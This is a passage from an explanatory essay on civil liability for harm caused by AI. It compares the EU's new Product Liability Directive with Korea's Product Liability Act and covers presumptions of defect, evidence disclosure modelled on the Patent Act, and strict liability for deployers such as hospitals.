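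Scholars at the Henri Capitant congress, held in Seoul in June 2025, proposed ways to solve that problem of proof. Asia Business Daily reported that Ko Yugang of Seoul National University found very few countries with entirely new liability systems for AI. The scholars said victims have difficulty because AI is opaque, can learn without direct commands and is connected to other systems. They supported presumptions and disclosure orders, but wanted fair standards for when a business escapes liability and how several liable parties share the cost.

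Business groups object to the European version of this approach. The DIHK, Germany's chamber of industry and commerce, complained that the government's draft law went beyond what the Directive required on the burden of proof and would create disproportionate paperwork. It also thought the Directive itself had shifted a settled balance against companies without solid reasons. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants official guidance on the presumptions. That request seems reasonable, because the presumptions depend heavily on the meaning of "excessive". The complaint about balance is harder to accept, because the developer usually holds the evidence and can rebut every presumption.

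Another possibility is to let victims rely on AI regulation itself. Park Shin-uk's 2025 article on what AI statutes mean for private law, *최근 인공지능법제의 사법(私法)상 함의*, explores whether the EU's AI Act could give individuals legal rights that it does not expressly grant. Under German law, anyone who breaches a statute protecting others is liable for the damage. Korea has no equivalent provision, so Park considers a damages claim very unlikely there. A breach could still serve as evidence of negligence, as the lawyers writing in Chambers expect for the AI Basic Act.

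### What Korea could add to its existing Act

Park also thinks the Directive now differs too much from Korea's Product Liability Act for a simple comparison. Most of the Directive's rules still have an obvious place in that Act, but the Parliament's 2020 plan does not.

| European rule | Korean law now | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Software is a product however the customer receives it | Products are movable objects | Amend the definition |
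| The manufacturer is liable for software and updates it controls | The Act looks mainly to the time of supply | Amend the defences and the presumption |
| A likely defect is enough when proof is excessively difficult | The victim must prove the facts behind the presumption | Add a second presumption |
| Refusing to disclose evidence leads to a presumed defect | Courts can order production of identified documents | Add a disclosure article |
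| Presumed causation in fault claims (withdrawn) | The victim proves causation | New statute or Civil Act amendment |
| Strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators (2020 draft) | Special regimes, such as the one for cars | New statute |

The first two changes belong together. If lawmakers changed only the definition, a developer could admit that its program was a product but argue that it had no fault when supplied and that a later update introduced one. The 2017 review would then have been at least partly right.

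Disclosure would be a bigger step, but Korea has a model in its Patent Act. Courts in patent cases can order a party to produce materials despite a claim of trade secrecy if they are essential to proving infringement or damages. If the party refuses, the court can accept the opponent's claims about the materials. A similar article in the Product Liability Act would help the patient only against the developer and others liable under that Act. The same help against the hospital would require a change to general civil procedure.

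Strict liability for hospitals and other deployers does not fit the Product Liability Act, because they would be liable for using a product that someone else made. A new statute would have to specify which AI uses are dangerous enough for strict liability, whether to cap awards and who must insure. It could follow the system for cars, in which an insurer pays first. A patient whose physician reasonably relied on an AI program would then receive compensation even if nobody could prove a defect. An amendment that changed only the rules of evidence could not guarantee this.
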